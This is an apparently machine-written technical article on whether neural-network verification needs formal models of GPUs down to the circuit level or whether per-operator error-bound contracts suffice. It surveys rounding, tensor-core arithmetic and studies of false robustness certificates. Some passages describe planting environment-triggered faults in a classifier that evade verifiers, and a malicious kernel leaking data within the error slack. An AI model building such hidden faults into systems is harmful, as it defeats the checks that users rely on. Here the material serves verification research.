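# Do end-to-end machine-learning proofs need formal models of accelerators down to the silicon?

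## What a proof about a neural network assumes about the chip

Neural network verification means proving mathematical statements about trained neural networks. A typical result is a robustness certificate, a proof that a network gives the same label to every image within a fixed distance of a given image. The person who writes such a proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, built from matrix multiplications and some simpler operations, and proves the property for that function.

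In practice, a neural network runs as a program on an accelerator, a chip built for the large matrix multiplications of machine learning. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from NVIDIA. An NVIDIA GPU stores numbers in 32, 16 or fewer bits, rounds the results of its arithmetic, and executes machine instructions that NVIDIA documents only in part. The function in the proof therefore differs from the computation on the chip, and a guarantee about the function covers the computation only under assumptions about everything in between. One view is that the proof needs a formal model of the accelerator that goes all the way to its hardware design. Another is that it's enough to state a limit on the error of each operation and trust the vendor to keep within it.

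### From the network to the silicon

Suppose one layer of a trained network multiplies a matrix of activations A by a matrix of weights B, and each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products.

The developer supplies the trained network, usually as a program in the PyTorch framework plus a file of weights. Verification tools usually read a computation graph exported from that program. The graph's nodes are operators (tensor-level functions such as matrix multiplication or softmax), and its edges carry tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass between operators. The export can introduce errors. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for stating and checking claims about networks in the proof assistant Lean, describes several ways this happens. An exporter that works by tracing records only the operations of one run, so it omits any branch that run did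 not take. Exchange formats' operator definitions change between versions, so the meaning of a graph depends on which version applies. If the exported graph has the wrong padding convention or attention mask, the certificate is valid, but for a different network from the one deployed.

The framework or the exchange format defines what each operator means. In matrix multiplication, for example, entry (i, j) of the result is the sum over k of A_ik × B_kj, but this definition is incomplete until it specifies what kind of numbers these are. George and colleagues make this explicit by giving one graph several meanings, one over the real numbers, one over 32-bit floating-point numbers, and others over intervals and similar ranges. Most verification methods work over the reals or a simplified numerical model, but the chip uses neither.

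A GPU kernel is the program that carries out one or more operators on the GPU. It may come from a vendor library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, be generated by a compiler, or be written by hand. For our multiplication, it cuts the matrices into tiles, assigns the tiles to thousands of threads, and combines their partial sums. The operator's definition leaves the order of those additions to the kernel. NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026) notes that changing the number of threads per block changes how the additions are grouped. A kernel may also contain a data race, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and the result depends on timing.

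NVIDIA's compiler turns the kernel into PTX, the instruction set of a virtual machine that stays stable while the real GPUs change. PTX has a matrix instruction, mma, which multiplies two small blocks and adds a third. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0* specifies in detail which thread holds which element of each block, but gives much less detail about the arithmetic. For 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point inputs, it leaves the order of accumulation, the rounding and the handling of the very smallest numbers "unspecified". It does specify the rounding for 64-bit inputs, but neural networks rarely use them.

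An assembler then translates PTX into SASS, the instructions that the GPU executes. The graphics driver can redo this translation on the user's machine at run time, so the final code may not exist yet when someone writes the proof. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a PTX matrix instruction that uses the tensor cores, NVIDIA's dedicated matrix units, on the Volta and Turing generations. On the later Ampere generation, the same instruction becomes a series of ordinary multiply-and-add steps on slower units, with quite different numerical properties. The public reference for SASS, NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities*, describes each instruction in a few words. Its full entry for the tensor-core instruction HMMA is "Matrix Multiply and Accumulate". Programmers of open-source graphics drivers get some of the missing details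 by reverse engineering, as Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* shows.

The register-transfer level (RTL) is the layer below SASS. It describes the circuit as registers and the logic between them, and design software generates the chip's layout from it. The vendor writes the RTL and keeps it secret. A design error can make the RTL depart from the instruction set, for example if a multiplier gives wrong results for a few rare inputs. A foundry manufactures the chip from the layout. A defect, ageing or a stray particle can make one chip behave differently from its RTL and from other chips of the same model.

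### Rounding, and why the order of a sum matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so most real numbers have no exact counterpart in the format. The IEEE 754 standard deals with this by demanding correct rounding. Brain, Tinelli and colleagues, in *An Automatable Formal Semantics for IEEE-754 Floating-Point Arithmetic*, turn the standard's prose into formal logic, and the central idea survives in one line: perform the operation as if on real numbers, then round once to a number that the format can hold. When rounding goes to the nearest such number, and the result is neither too large nor too small for the format, the computed value of an operation with exact result t is

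t × (1 + d), with |d| at most u.

The constant u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of a single correctly rounded operation. It is 2^-24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^-11 in 16-bit half precision.

A single correctly rounded addition is as accurate as the format permits, but the result of two successive additions can depend on their order. NVIDIA gives an example with three 32-bit floating-point numbers, the next representable numbers after 2, 1 and 8. Their exact sum exceeds 11 by 11 × 2^-23. Adding the first two and then the third gives an excess of 16 × 2^-23, while adding the last two and then the first gives 8 × 2^-23. Any processor that follows the standard will reproduce both results, so neither is a malfunction.

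The discrepancy can be much larger when large terms cancel. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, because the next representable number is 16,777,218 and ties round to the number with the even significand. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Because floating-point addition is not associative, a kernel that regroups a sum to run faster computes a slightly different function.

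### Refinement, contracts and the trust boundary

An implementation refines a specification when the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. Refinement is useful because it is transitive. If the SASS refines the PTX and the PTX refines a specification of the kernel, then anything true of every behaviour the specification allows is also true of every behaviour of the SASS. Such a chain could in principle run from the operator to the RTL.

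The top-level specification has to allow a range of answers, because a floating-point program rarely returns the exact real-number result and so does not refine exact matrix multiplication. A contract defines how wide that range is and when it applies. It is an assume-guarantee statement: if the inputs and the environment meet stated conditions, then the output meets a stated property. For numerical code, the property is usually an error bound, a limit on how far the computed result can be from the exact one.

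Every verification project has a trust boundary, the line between what it proves and what it assumes. George and colleagues draw theirs above the GPU kernels, which they treat as runtime interfaces rather than verified code. The residual trust beyond that line is in vendors, tools and particular chips.

### The two positions

Defenders of the silicon-level position hold that a guarantee about a running system requires a formal model of the accelerator down to its RTL, with a proof that each layer refines the one above. Without such a model, they argue, the hardware contract is an unproven premise, and a theorem derived from it no longer covers what the machine did if the hardware violates it even once. Testing cannot prove that the hardware meets the contract, because even a dot product of two vectors of 32 eight-bit numbers has 2^512 possible inputs. Nor can anyone derive the contract from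 the documentation while the documentation leaves order and rounding unspecified. Some AI safety researchers also worry that a capable adversary would look for whichever layer the proof left out. Defenders of the position can accept that a foundry may produce a bad chip and still insist that the chip's design is a mathematical object that one can prove things about.

Defenders of contracts argue that the only hardware fact a theorem about a network needs is an upper limit on each operator's error, so a contract that states the limit is enough, and the vendor can be responsible for meeting it. A good error bound holds for many kernels, compilers and chips, whereas a model of one GPU's circuitry would need redoing for the next generation, and the vendor might not release the RTL needed to build it. Even a proof about RTL depends on the foundry making the chip correctly, so both approaches require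 some trust. Defenders of contracts prefer to place that trust in a short list of statements that people can read, test and monitor.

Vendors already publish statements of this kind. NVIDIA guarantees that the sine function in its double-precision library returns a result within two units in the last place of the correctly rounded one. But in the legal notice of the same document, NVIDIA makes no warranty that the information is accurate or complete, and adds that its products are not designed for aircraft, medical or life-support equipment, where one would most want a proof.

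### A contract for one operator

For matrix multiplication the contract rests on a classical result about dot products, since each entry of the output is the dot product of a row of A with a column of B. Let the vectors x and y have n entries each. Then

|computed − exact| ≤ g_n × (|x_1 y_1| + … + |x_n y_n|), where g_n = nu/(1 − nu) and nu < 1.

Each product x_i y_i picks up one factor (1 + d) when the multiplication rounds, and another such factor from each addition it passes through on its way to the final sum. However the n terms are grouped, no term passes through more than n − 1 additions. Every product is therefore multiplied by at most n factors, each within u of 1, so its relative error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1, which is no larger than g_n. Regrouping the sum changes which factors attach to which product, but not the maximum number of them, so the bound holds for any summation order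 and the contract need not specify threads, tiles or blocks.

Jeannerod and Rump (2013) showed in *Improved error bounds for inner products in floating-point arithmetic* that nu can replace g_n for any n, and extended the result to matrix products. With the classical constant, the contract for our operator is as follows.

Assume that A and B hold finite 32-bit numbers and that the kernel adds up the n products for each entry, using each product exactly once, in any order. Assume also that nothing overflows or underflows and that every multiplication and addition is correctly rounded to nearest.

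Guarantee that each computed entry differs from the exact one by at most g_n times the sum of the absolute values of its products.

With n = 4,096 and u = 2^-24, nu is 2^-12 and g_n is 1/4095. If all the products have the same sign, this guarantees a relative error of at most about 0.00024. If they cancel, the allowed error can be large relative to the result. For example, the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 is exactly 1, but the bound allows an error of about 6.

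Jeannerod and Rump note that the error is usually far smaller than the bound in practice, but they also construct vectors that very nearly attain it. In their construction, the first product rounds to 1 and each of the others is slightly less than u. If the products are added one at a time from the left, each small product is too small to change the running total, so the result is exactly 1, while the true sum is close to 1 + nu. Adding the small products to each other first would eliminate most of this error. For pairwise summation, the constant in the bound depends on about log2(n) + 1 rounding steps instead of n. In our example that means 13 steps instead of 4,096, which makes the bound about three hundred times tighter. Knowing what the lower layers do is therefore useful even to someone who only wants an error bound.

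The error bounds for individual operators can be combined into a bound for the whole network. Suppose operator k has error at most e_k, and the operators after it can stretch a difference in their input by a factor of at most L_k. The network's output is then off by at most E, the sum of all the e_k × L_k. If the proof over the real numbers shows that the winning label's score beats every other by more than 2E, the label on the machine is the same as the label in the proof. For a robustness certificate, the contract position needs only these operator error bounds from the hardware, and the reasoning is sound as long as the contracts are true and E is small enough to be useful.

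With 16-bit accumulation, E is no longer useful. Here u is 2^-11, so nu is 2 and the classical bound does not apply. The sharper bound applies but only limits the error to twice the sum of the absolute products. A device that always returned zero would satisfy this contract, because its error would be at most that sum. The sharper bound rules out such a device only for sums of fewer than 2,048 terms. When the accumulators are 16-bit, NVIDIA's documentation promises only accumulation with "at least half precision", so a contract based on that sentence alone would allow a device that always returns zero for a layer of this size.

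### The assumption beneath the bound

Some of the contract's conditions concern software, and a careful engineer can check them. One requires the kernel to add up the n products and no others. This allows tiling but excludes Strassen's method and other fast algorithms that rearrange the multiplication itself, a limit Jeannerod and Rump note in a footnote.

Overflow and underflow are harder to handle. The largest finite number in half precision is 65,504, which a long sum can easily exceed. Underflow is harder to notice. If every product is too small for the format, the computed result is zero and the error equals the entire sum of absolute values. NVIDIA explains that the GPU raises no flag in either case. A proof therefore needs a separate argument, based on the range of the inputs, that neither occurs.

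The dispute is about the remaining condition, that every addition is correctly rounded. GPUs implement IEEE 754, which requires correct rounding only for single operations. For sums and dot products, the standard lets an implementation associate the terms in any order and use a wider format internally, and no standard governs the matrix-multiply instruction (Mikaitis 2026, *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, a talk on reconstructing these units from tests). A GPU can therefore comply fully with IEEE 754 and still contain a matrix unit to which the classical derivation does not apply. Valpey and colleagues found that tensor cores truncate where the derivation assumes correct rounding.

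Anyone who knows how the unit truncates can still derive a replacement error bound with different constants. The contract side considers this enough to fix the proof, since the constants can be obtained from the vendor or measured. The silicon side thinks this concedes its main point, because the new constants are claims about a circuit and nobody can prove them without a model of that circuit.

### Properties that no error bound expresses

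So far the guarantee has concerned numbers, but people also want to know that a GPU kernel reads and writes only its own memory (memory safety), that one customer's job on a shared GPU cannot observe or disturb another's (isolation), and that the kernel eventually finishes (termination). A contract can cover these, since its guarantee may be any property, but an error bound cannot, because it restricts only the results a kernel returns. A kernel could meet the bound while overwriting a neighboring array, or while hanging and returning nothing.

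These properties depend on parts of the machine that a rounding analysis doesn't cover, such as how it schedules threads. On NVIDIA GPUs before Volta, each group of 32 threads, called a warp, shared a single program counter. If one thread waited for a lock that another thread in the same warp held, the program could deadlock. According to NVIDIA, Volta gave each thread its own execution state, which lets threads in the same warp signal each other and exchange data.

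Numerical contracts also depend on these properties. The mma instruction has undefined behaviour if any thread in the warp has already exited, or if the threads execute it with different options. A proof must rule out both cases, which requires reasoning about control flow, before it can apply an error bound to the result.

The slack in the error bound also makes isolation harder to prove. In our example the contract tolerates a relative error of about 2^-12, while the format resolves steps of about 2^-23, so thousands of representable numbers lie between the smallest and largest permitted answers. A malicious or faulty implementation could choose among them according to another program's data, and so leak about twelve bits with every entry of the matrix. Every entry would still satisfy the contract, so the implementation would refine the specification. To rule out the leak, one has to show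 that runs differing only in the other program's data produce the same outputs, which requires a model of what else on the chip can influence the result.

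## Robustness certificates that fail in floating-point arithmetic

The robustness certificate for an image x covers every image within distance ε of x, a set called the ball of radius ε around x. The classifier computes a score for each class and assigns the label with the highest score. The proof therefore has to show that the margin, the score for x's label minus any other score, stays positive everywhere in the ball.

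Given enough time, complete verifiers either prove that an image is robust or find a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers use a pessimistic estimate that takes less computation, so they fail to certify some robust images. Suppose a complete verifier correctly proves that, over the real numbers, the smallest margin in the ball is 10^-8. If rounding can move the deployed network's margins by 10^-6, the ball may contain an image for which the chip computes a negative margin, and the network would then change its label inside the certified region.

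### Wrong labels inside the certified ball

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that a verifier certified as robust but whose classification could still be changed within the certified ball. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a commercial optimisation solver, and small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They dimmed a test image until the verifier only just certified it, found a point in the ball where the margin almost vanishes, and tried tiny random changes there until the running network's classification changed.

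They did this for 32 images from each dataset and for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, two on a CPU and three on an NVIDIA GPU. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that refuted the certificate. A GPU routine that uses Winograd's algorithm, which saves time but produces larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82, compared with 8 for the GPU routine based on ordinary matrix multiplication.

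Jia and Rinard reject verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 as a fix, even though these images sit at the very edge of robustness. No theorem establishes how much smaller the claimed radius has to be, and anyone who chooses the weights can enlarge the gap. Jia and Rinard asked developers of verifiers to state what their results require of the implementation, in effect a contract.

Six years later, the field's annual competition still has to work around the problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample can give different outputs on different hardware, so the competition also scores tools with a tolerance of 10^-6. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that such tolerances cause trouble because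 relaxing the constraints changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the relaxed one.

The organisers now run every submitted counterexample through one fixed version of one runtime on a CPU. An input whose outputs miss a violation by up to 10^-4 still earns full points, but only an exact violation counts against a rival tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline verdicts, though reproducible under this rule, still depend on the implementation.

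### Exact arithmetic in the verifier is not enough

Rounding can make a robustness certificate false in two ways. The verifier is a numerical program, so its rounding errors can lead to a wrong conclusion about the real-number network. Even when that conclusion is correct, it may not hold for the deployed network, because the deployed network also rounds.

Errors of the first kind still occur in leading tools. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) ran four verifiers on nine instances from a benchmark designed to expose wrong answers. They switched off the tools' separate counterexample searches to test only the proving part. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, reported two networks as safe although other tools found counterexamples. The GPU version of the verifier PyRAT made the same mistake on both.

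The standard remedy is directed rounding. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval it computes always contains the exact value. PyRAT does this on a CPU, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over rounding direction. The remedy is slow. With a five-minute limit on each of the nine instances, the CPU version of PyRAT finished one. Tsao and Talbot's solver, which uses directed rounding on both CPU and GPU, gave no wrong answers but finished only two.

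Directed rounding guarantees that the interval contains the real-number result, but the chip computes a floating-point result instead. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) isolates this second kind of error by testing a certifier that Murray had built earlier with James Tobler and Hira Taqdees Syeda. The certifier computes in exact rational arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so its own rounding cannot be at fault. Murray still found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, and stopped after collecting 30 for each.

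When the networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic, the false certificates had radii between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, far too small to be of practical interest. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii reached about 9 × 10^-3. At the radii normally certified for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched the ordinary 8-bit images around each certified test image and found no failure. The certificates held up in practice, but only because the rounding errors happened to be tiny. The certifier did not account for them.

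Murray then changed the networks so that large constants enter at one layer and cancel at the next. Over the reals, this barely changes the network, and the certifier's results stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cancellation leaves rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The MNIST classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual radius. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the classifier labels differently. For CIFAR-10, the number was 370, or 7.9% of the certificates. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher.

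### The environment as part of the network

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) draws the stronger conclusion that the deployed network is a different mathematical object from the one in the proof. It writes the theoretical network as f(x; θ), where θ is the weights, and the deployed one as r(x; θ, E), where E is the execution environment, including the number format, hardware, library and order of operations. If that order varies from run to run, r is a set of possible outputs. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the value of f, and practically sound if they contain every possible value of r.

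A verifier that is sound in theory can be unsound in practice, as the order-dependent sum of 16,777,216, −16,777,216 and 1 from the previous section shows. A verifier that adds the three numbers in this order, with directed rounding, returns the interval [1, 1]. A GPU kernel that adds the 1 before the negative number returns 0, which lies outside that interval. If the verifier had used the kernel's order, it would have returned [0, 2], which contains both answers.

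Szász and colleagues prove more generally that interval arithmetic is sound for a deployed sum if it adds the terms in the same order as the deployment, but there is no such guarantee if the order is unknown. They suspect that searching for the worst order instead is an NP-hard problem.

For their experiments they hid a component in an MNIST classifier that reacts to the precision or the order of the arithmetic and, in the wrong environment, spoils the labels. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another did the reverse. A third version reacted to the order of a sum, and its accuracy depended on details that few users would think relevant, such as the batch size, which is the number of images the network processes at once:

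| Batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

They also ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on such networks. All ten configurations detected the problem in the network from the table but missed it in the precision-sensitive network and in the hardest of the order-sensitive ones, although the problem never appeared in that last network in any of the eight environments tested.

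Someone had to plant these faults deliberately, and Szász and colleagues did not find them in ordinary networks. The verifiers also had no description of the deployment environment, so calling this a failure at their own task is a little unfair. The result matters most to a user who gets the weights from a stranger, because a certificate that doesn't name the environment offers no protection against a fault of this kind.

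Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the environment, preferably a deterministic one that the verifier follows in every detail. This tends to support the silicon-level position. A less demanding alternative is to use an error bound that holds for every order of summation. In the example with three numbers, the dot-product bound from the previous section allows an error of about 6. A verifier that used it would have to allow for both 0 and 1, and would refuse the certificate if the label depended on the difference. The contract must still name the number format, because the bound for 64-bit arithmetic does not apply to a 32-bit run. Using such a bound also loses precision, and the loss accumulates from layer to layer.

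### How error bounds compose across layers

Let d_k be the largest rounding error that layer k adds by itself, and let L_k be the layer's gain, the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference in its input. (In the previous section L_k covered all the later operators together. Here it covers one layer.) If e_k limits the total error after layer k, then

e_k = L_k × e_(k−1) + d_k, with e_0 = 0 when the input is exact.

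The first term is the error from earlier layers multiplied by the current layer's gain, and the second is the error the current layer adds. For three layers, each with gain 10 and local error 10^-6, the total error is at most 10^-6 after the first layer, 10 × 10^-6 + 10^-6 = 1.1 × 10^-5 after the second, and 1.11 × 10^-4 after the third. The margin in the real-number proof must exceed twice that final error, 2.22 × 10^-4, because rounding could lower the winning score and raise a rival one.

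Over n layers with the same gain L and local error d, the total is d × (L^n − 1)/(L − 1), or simply n × d when L is 1. For d = 10^-6 this gives:

| Layers | Gain 1 | Gain 2 | Gain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000003 | 0.000007 | 0.000111 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1,111 |
| 30 | 0.00003 | 1,074 | 10^23 |

The bound hardly depends on depth at a gain of 1, but it is useless after ten layers at a gain of 10. The real error is usually much smaller than the bound, because it is unlikely that every layer amplifies the incoming error by the maximum. *LAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to run language models in mixed precision, also notes the exponential growth and focuses on the local error of each step, which is easier to control. *TAO* (2025) also bounds the error of each operator separately, and checks those bounds while the model runs.

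### A certificate with room for rounding

Murray's repair applies this kind of recursion to Lipschitz-based certification. If a margin has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most L × r, so an image is robust over the reals if its margin exceeds L × ε. Murray keeps this real-number constant and bounds the rounding error separately, for every input in the ball. A larger constant would not account for rounding, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

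The usual rounding model fails if a result overflows, so each layer first has to pass an overflow test. Murray tracks two quantities. R_k limits the length of the exact activation vector after layer k, and D_k limits the distance between the exact vector and the computed one. They start from R_0 = ‖x‖ + ε and D_0 = 0. For layers that end in the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero,

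R_k = ‖W_k‖ × R_(k−1) + ‖b_k‖,

where b_k is the bias vector and ‖W_k‖ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the most it can stretch any vector. The computed vector that enters layer k has length at most R_(k−1) + D_(k−1). Multiplying this by the length of the longest row of W_k gives S_k, a limit on the sum of absolute products in any of the layer's dot products. With n inputs to the layer, overflow is impossible if

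S_k × (1 + u)^n + the largest bias + a tiny allowance for underflow

is below the largest finite number of the format, and if no single product can reach that number. Once a layer passes, the rounding model applies to it and gives

D_k = α_k × D_(k−1) + β_k.

Here α_k is the gain, which equals ‖W_k‖ plus a small correction for rounding, and β_k is the new error. Both depend on κ = (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1, which is roughly (n + 1)u. The main part of β_k is κ times R_(k−1) times the spectral norm of W_k with its entries replaced by their absolute values, so large activations lead to large errors. The next layer's overflow test then uses D_k.

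The certifier observes the computed margin at x and needs to know the computed margin at every other point x' of the ball. It gets there in three steps. The real margin at x is at least the computed one minus an error E_centre. The real margin at x' is lower by at most L × ε. The computed margin at x' is lower again by at most E_ball. The final check is therefore

computed margin at x − L × ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

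The underlying bound holds for any summation order, although Murray's proof, machine-checked in the proof assistant Rocq, assumes a sequential order. *Spec2Weights* (2026) certifies networks whose weights a language model writes from a specification, and it uses a similar layer-by-layer bound for 32-bit arithmetic. That bound also holds with or without fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding. It is tighter where a ReLU unit is certain to output zero, because adding an exact zero causes no rounding error.

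The new check rejects every false certificate that Murray had found. It rejects no true ones in 64-bit arithmetic, but it does reject some in 32-bit arithmetic, where Murray measured the following shares of test inputs certified on six networks. The last column adds measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network.

| Network | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst case | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
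| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certificates because its inputs are longer vectors and its certified radius is smaller, which makes the rounding error large compared with the perturbation that the certificate covers. Depth and width do not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses about one percentage point. Measurements from a 64-bit run of the network recover about half the loss. Murray measures how far the 32-bit activations at x lie from the 64-bit ones and adds the small worst-case error of the 64-bit run. The same run also gives tighter limits on the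 size of the activations across the ball. The result is still a proof because it includes the error bounds of the measurements.

The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, so n × u is 1.5 and the bound is useless. This failure is the weakest point in the case for contracts, because accelerators get much of their speed from short number formats. Murray suggests modelling units that multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which would make the error much smaller, but leaves this to future work.

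A developer could also avoid the problem by changing the network. Jia and Rinard point out that if all weights and activations are multiples of fixed, sufficiently coarse steps, then rounding the output to the nearest permitted value removes the implementation's error, so the verifier and the chip get exactly the same result. But the developer has to accept a quantized network, and the method still assumes some limit on the error it removes.

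### The cost of reasoning about every bit

An error bound doesn't specify exactly which number the chip returns, but some properties depend on it. For example, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases over the reals. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at a number slightly above 15, because the denominator rounds up. A tool that models each operation bit by bit can find this decrease. An error bound cannot rule it out, since a function can stay very close to SoftSign and still decrease in places.

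Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested how well bit-precise tools verify neural networks. They wrote 912 small verification problems as C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them with 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, a verifier solved 11% of the problems correctly and gave a wrong verdict on 3%. On the rest, it ran out of time or memory or gave no answer. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones, while ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones.

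Size was the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about single layers but fewer than 10% in every category of whole networks. It solved 3% of those about reinforcement-learning controllers, which come from the neural network competition. The 2026 version of ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts, down from ten for the 2025 version, but it solved 114 problems, down from 231. Many of the wrong verdicts by other tools involved functions from the C math library, whose exact rounding the language does not specify.

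Murray's method is only loosely comparable, because the properties and networks differ, but its certifier handles networks of at least 216,000 parameters in a few milliseconds per input, after a one-off computation of seconds to minutes. The C programs are also the easy case for bit-precise reasoning, because each fixes one order of operations on a processor with documented arithmetic. A GPU kernel adds thousands of threads, and instructions whose rounding may be known only to the vendor. A full hardware model would supply the missing semantics but would give the verifier even more detail to reason about.

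For robustness certificates, this evidence favours the contract position. A proof over the reals is not enough, but adding a sound error bound extends it to floating-point arithmetic without any description of threads, tiles or circuits. The only hardware details Murray's theorem needs are the number format's constants and the assumption that every addition and multiplication rounds to nearest. Murray found that TensorFlow breaks this assumption by replacing very small 32-bit results with zero, and worked out larger constants that cover this behaviour. The experiments ran on a laptop CPU, one operation at a time, where Murray could test that the arithmetic matched the theorem. Neither the theorem nor those tests establish whether a GPU's matrix unit satisfies any comparable assumption. The certifier is also about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, so the proof of the method does not verify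 the program.

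## The undocumented arithmetic of tensor cores

Murray's certificates, the classical dot-product bound and the operator bounds in *TAO* all rely on the assumption that each floating-point operation has a relative error of at most u. This assumption is false inside tensor cores, which do most of the additions when a neural network runs on an NVIDIA GPU. A tensor core adds a group of products at once in a fixed-point format and discards the bits that do not fit, instead of rounding after each addition.

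NVIDIA has published little about how tensor cores do arithmetic. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi et al., 2021) quotes the two relevant passages. According to the white paper on Volta, the first generation with tensor cores, the unit forms exact products of 16-bit numbers and accumulates them "using FP32 addition". The instruction-set documentation adds that for 32-bit results the accumulation has "at least single precision". Neither passage gives the number of products that the unit adds at once, the width of its adder, or how it handles bits that don't fit. The error depends on all three. Without these details, a reader could easily take the passages to describe a chain of ordinary 32-bit additions.

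No outside standard makes up for the missing documentation. The Open Compute Project, an industry consortium, has standardised 8-bit number formats but not the arithmetic on them. P3109, an IEEE project on formats for machine learning, does not require conforming hardware to support sums or dot products.

### How the unit adds

In each step, a tensor core takes a running total c and a group of products p_1 to p_b, and computes c + p_1 + … + p_b. Mikaitis and Faizan Khattak have reconstructed the procedure for half-precision inputs and 32-bit results:

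1. The unit multiplies each pair of inputs exactly. A half-precision number has 11 significant bits, so a product needs at most 22.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and c.
3. It shifts every other term to the right until all the binary points line up. It keeps a fixed number of binary places after the point and drops the rest, without rounding.
4. It adds the aligned terms as if they were integers. This is exact, because the adder has spare bits at the top for carries.
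5. It puts the total back into floating-point form and cuts it to 24 significant bits. The result is the running total for the next group.

The V100 (Volta) adds four products per step and keeps 23 bits after the binary point. The A100 (Ampere) adds eight and keeps 24, and the H100 (Hopper) adds sixteen and keeps 25. Including the one bit before the point, the totals are 24, 25 and 26 bits, which are the accumulation widths that *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) reports from earlier studies of the three GPUs.

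One bit can change the answer. Let c be 1 and let four products each equal 2^-24. The exact sum is 1 + 2^-22, which a 32-bit number can hold. The last place that the V100 keeps is worth 2^-23, so step 3 drops all four products and the result is 1. The A100 keeps one more place, so all four survive and the result is exact. Halving the products separates the A100 from the H100 in the same way:

| Sum | Exact result | V100 | A100 | H100 |
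|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + four products of 2^-24 | 1 + 2^-22 | 1 | 1 + 2^-22 | 1 + 2^-22 |
| 1 + four products of 2^-25 | 1 + 2^-23 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2^-23 |

The entries follow from the published models. Fasi et al. ran the first sum on a real V100 with the 1 in each of the five positions in turn, and got 1 every time. This showed that the unit aligns all the terms before adding any. If it had added even two of the small terms first, their sum of 2^-23 would have appeared in the result.

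### How outsiders found the details

All of this comes from experiments. Fasi et al. used a method that Brian Hickmann and Dennis Bradford introduced in 2019. They chose inputs for which two plausible designs would give different outputs, then checked which output the GPU returned. To find the rounding mode, for example, they had a V100 add 2^-23 + 2^-24 to 2. The nearest 32-bit number to the exact sum is 2 + 2^-22, but the V100 returned 2. With all signs reversed it returned −2, so they concluded that the tensor core rounds toward zero. They also found that it puts only the final total into floating-point form, and that the T4 (Turing) and the A100 keep one more bit than the V100. Each conclusion rests on the assumption, which they call "quite reasonable", that the hardware behaves the same way for all inputs.

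Someone who designs such tests by hand has to think of a difference before testing for it. Valpey and colleagues automated part of this work with an SMT solver, a program that takes a logical formula (here about bit patterns) and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. They described the tensor cores of Volta, Turing and Ampere in logic, with designs differing in rounding mode, precision and order of accumulation. Given two candidate designs, the solver searches for an input on which their outputs differ. If it finds one, running that input on the GPU eliminates at least one candidate. If it proves that there is none, the two designs compute the same function and no test can distinguish them.

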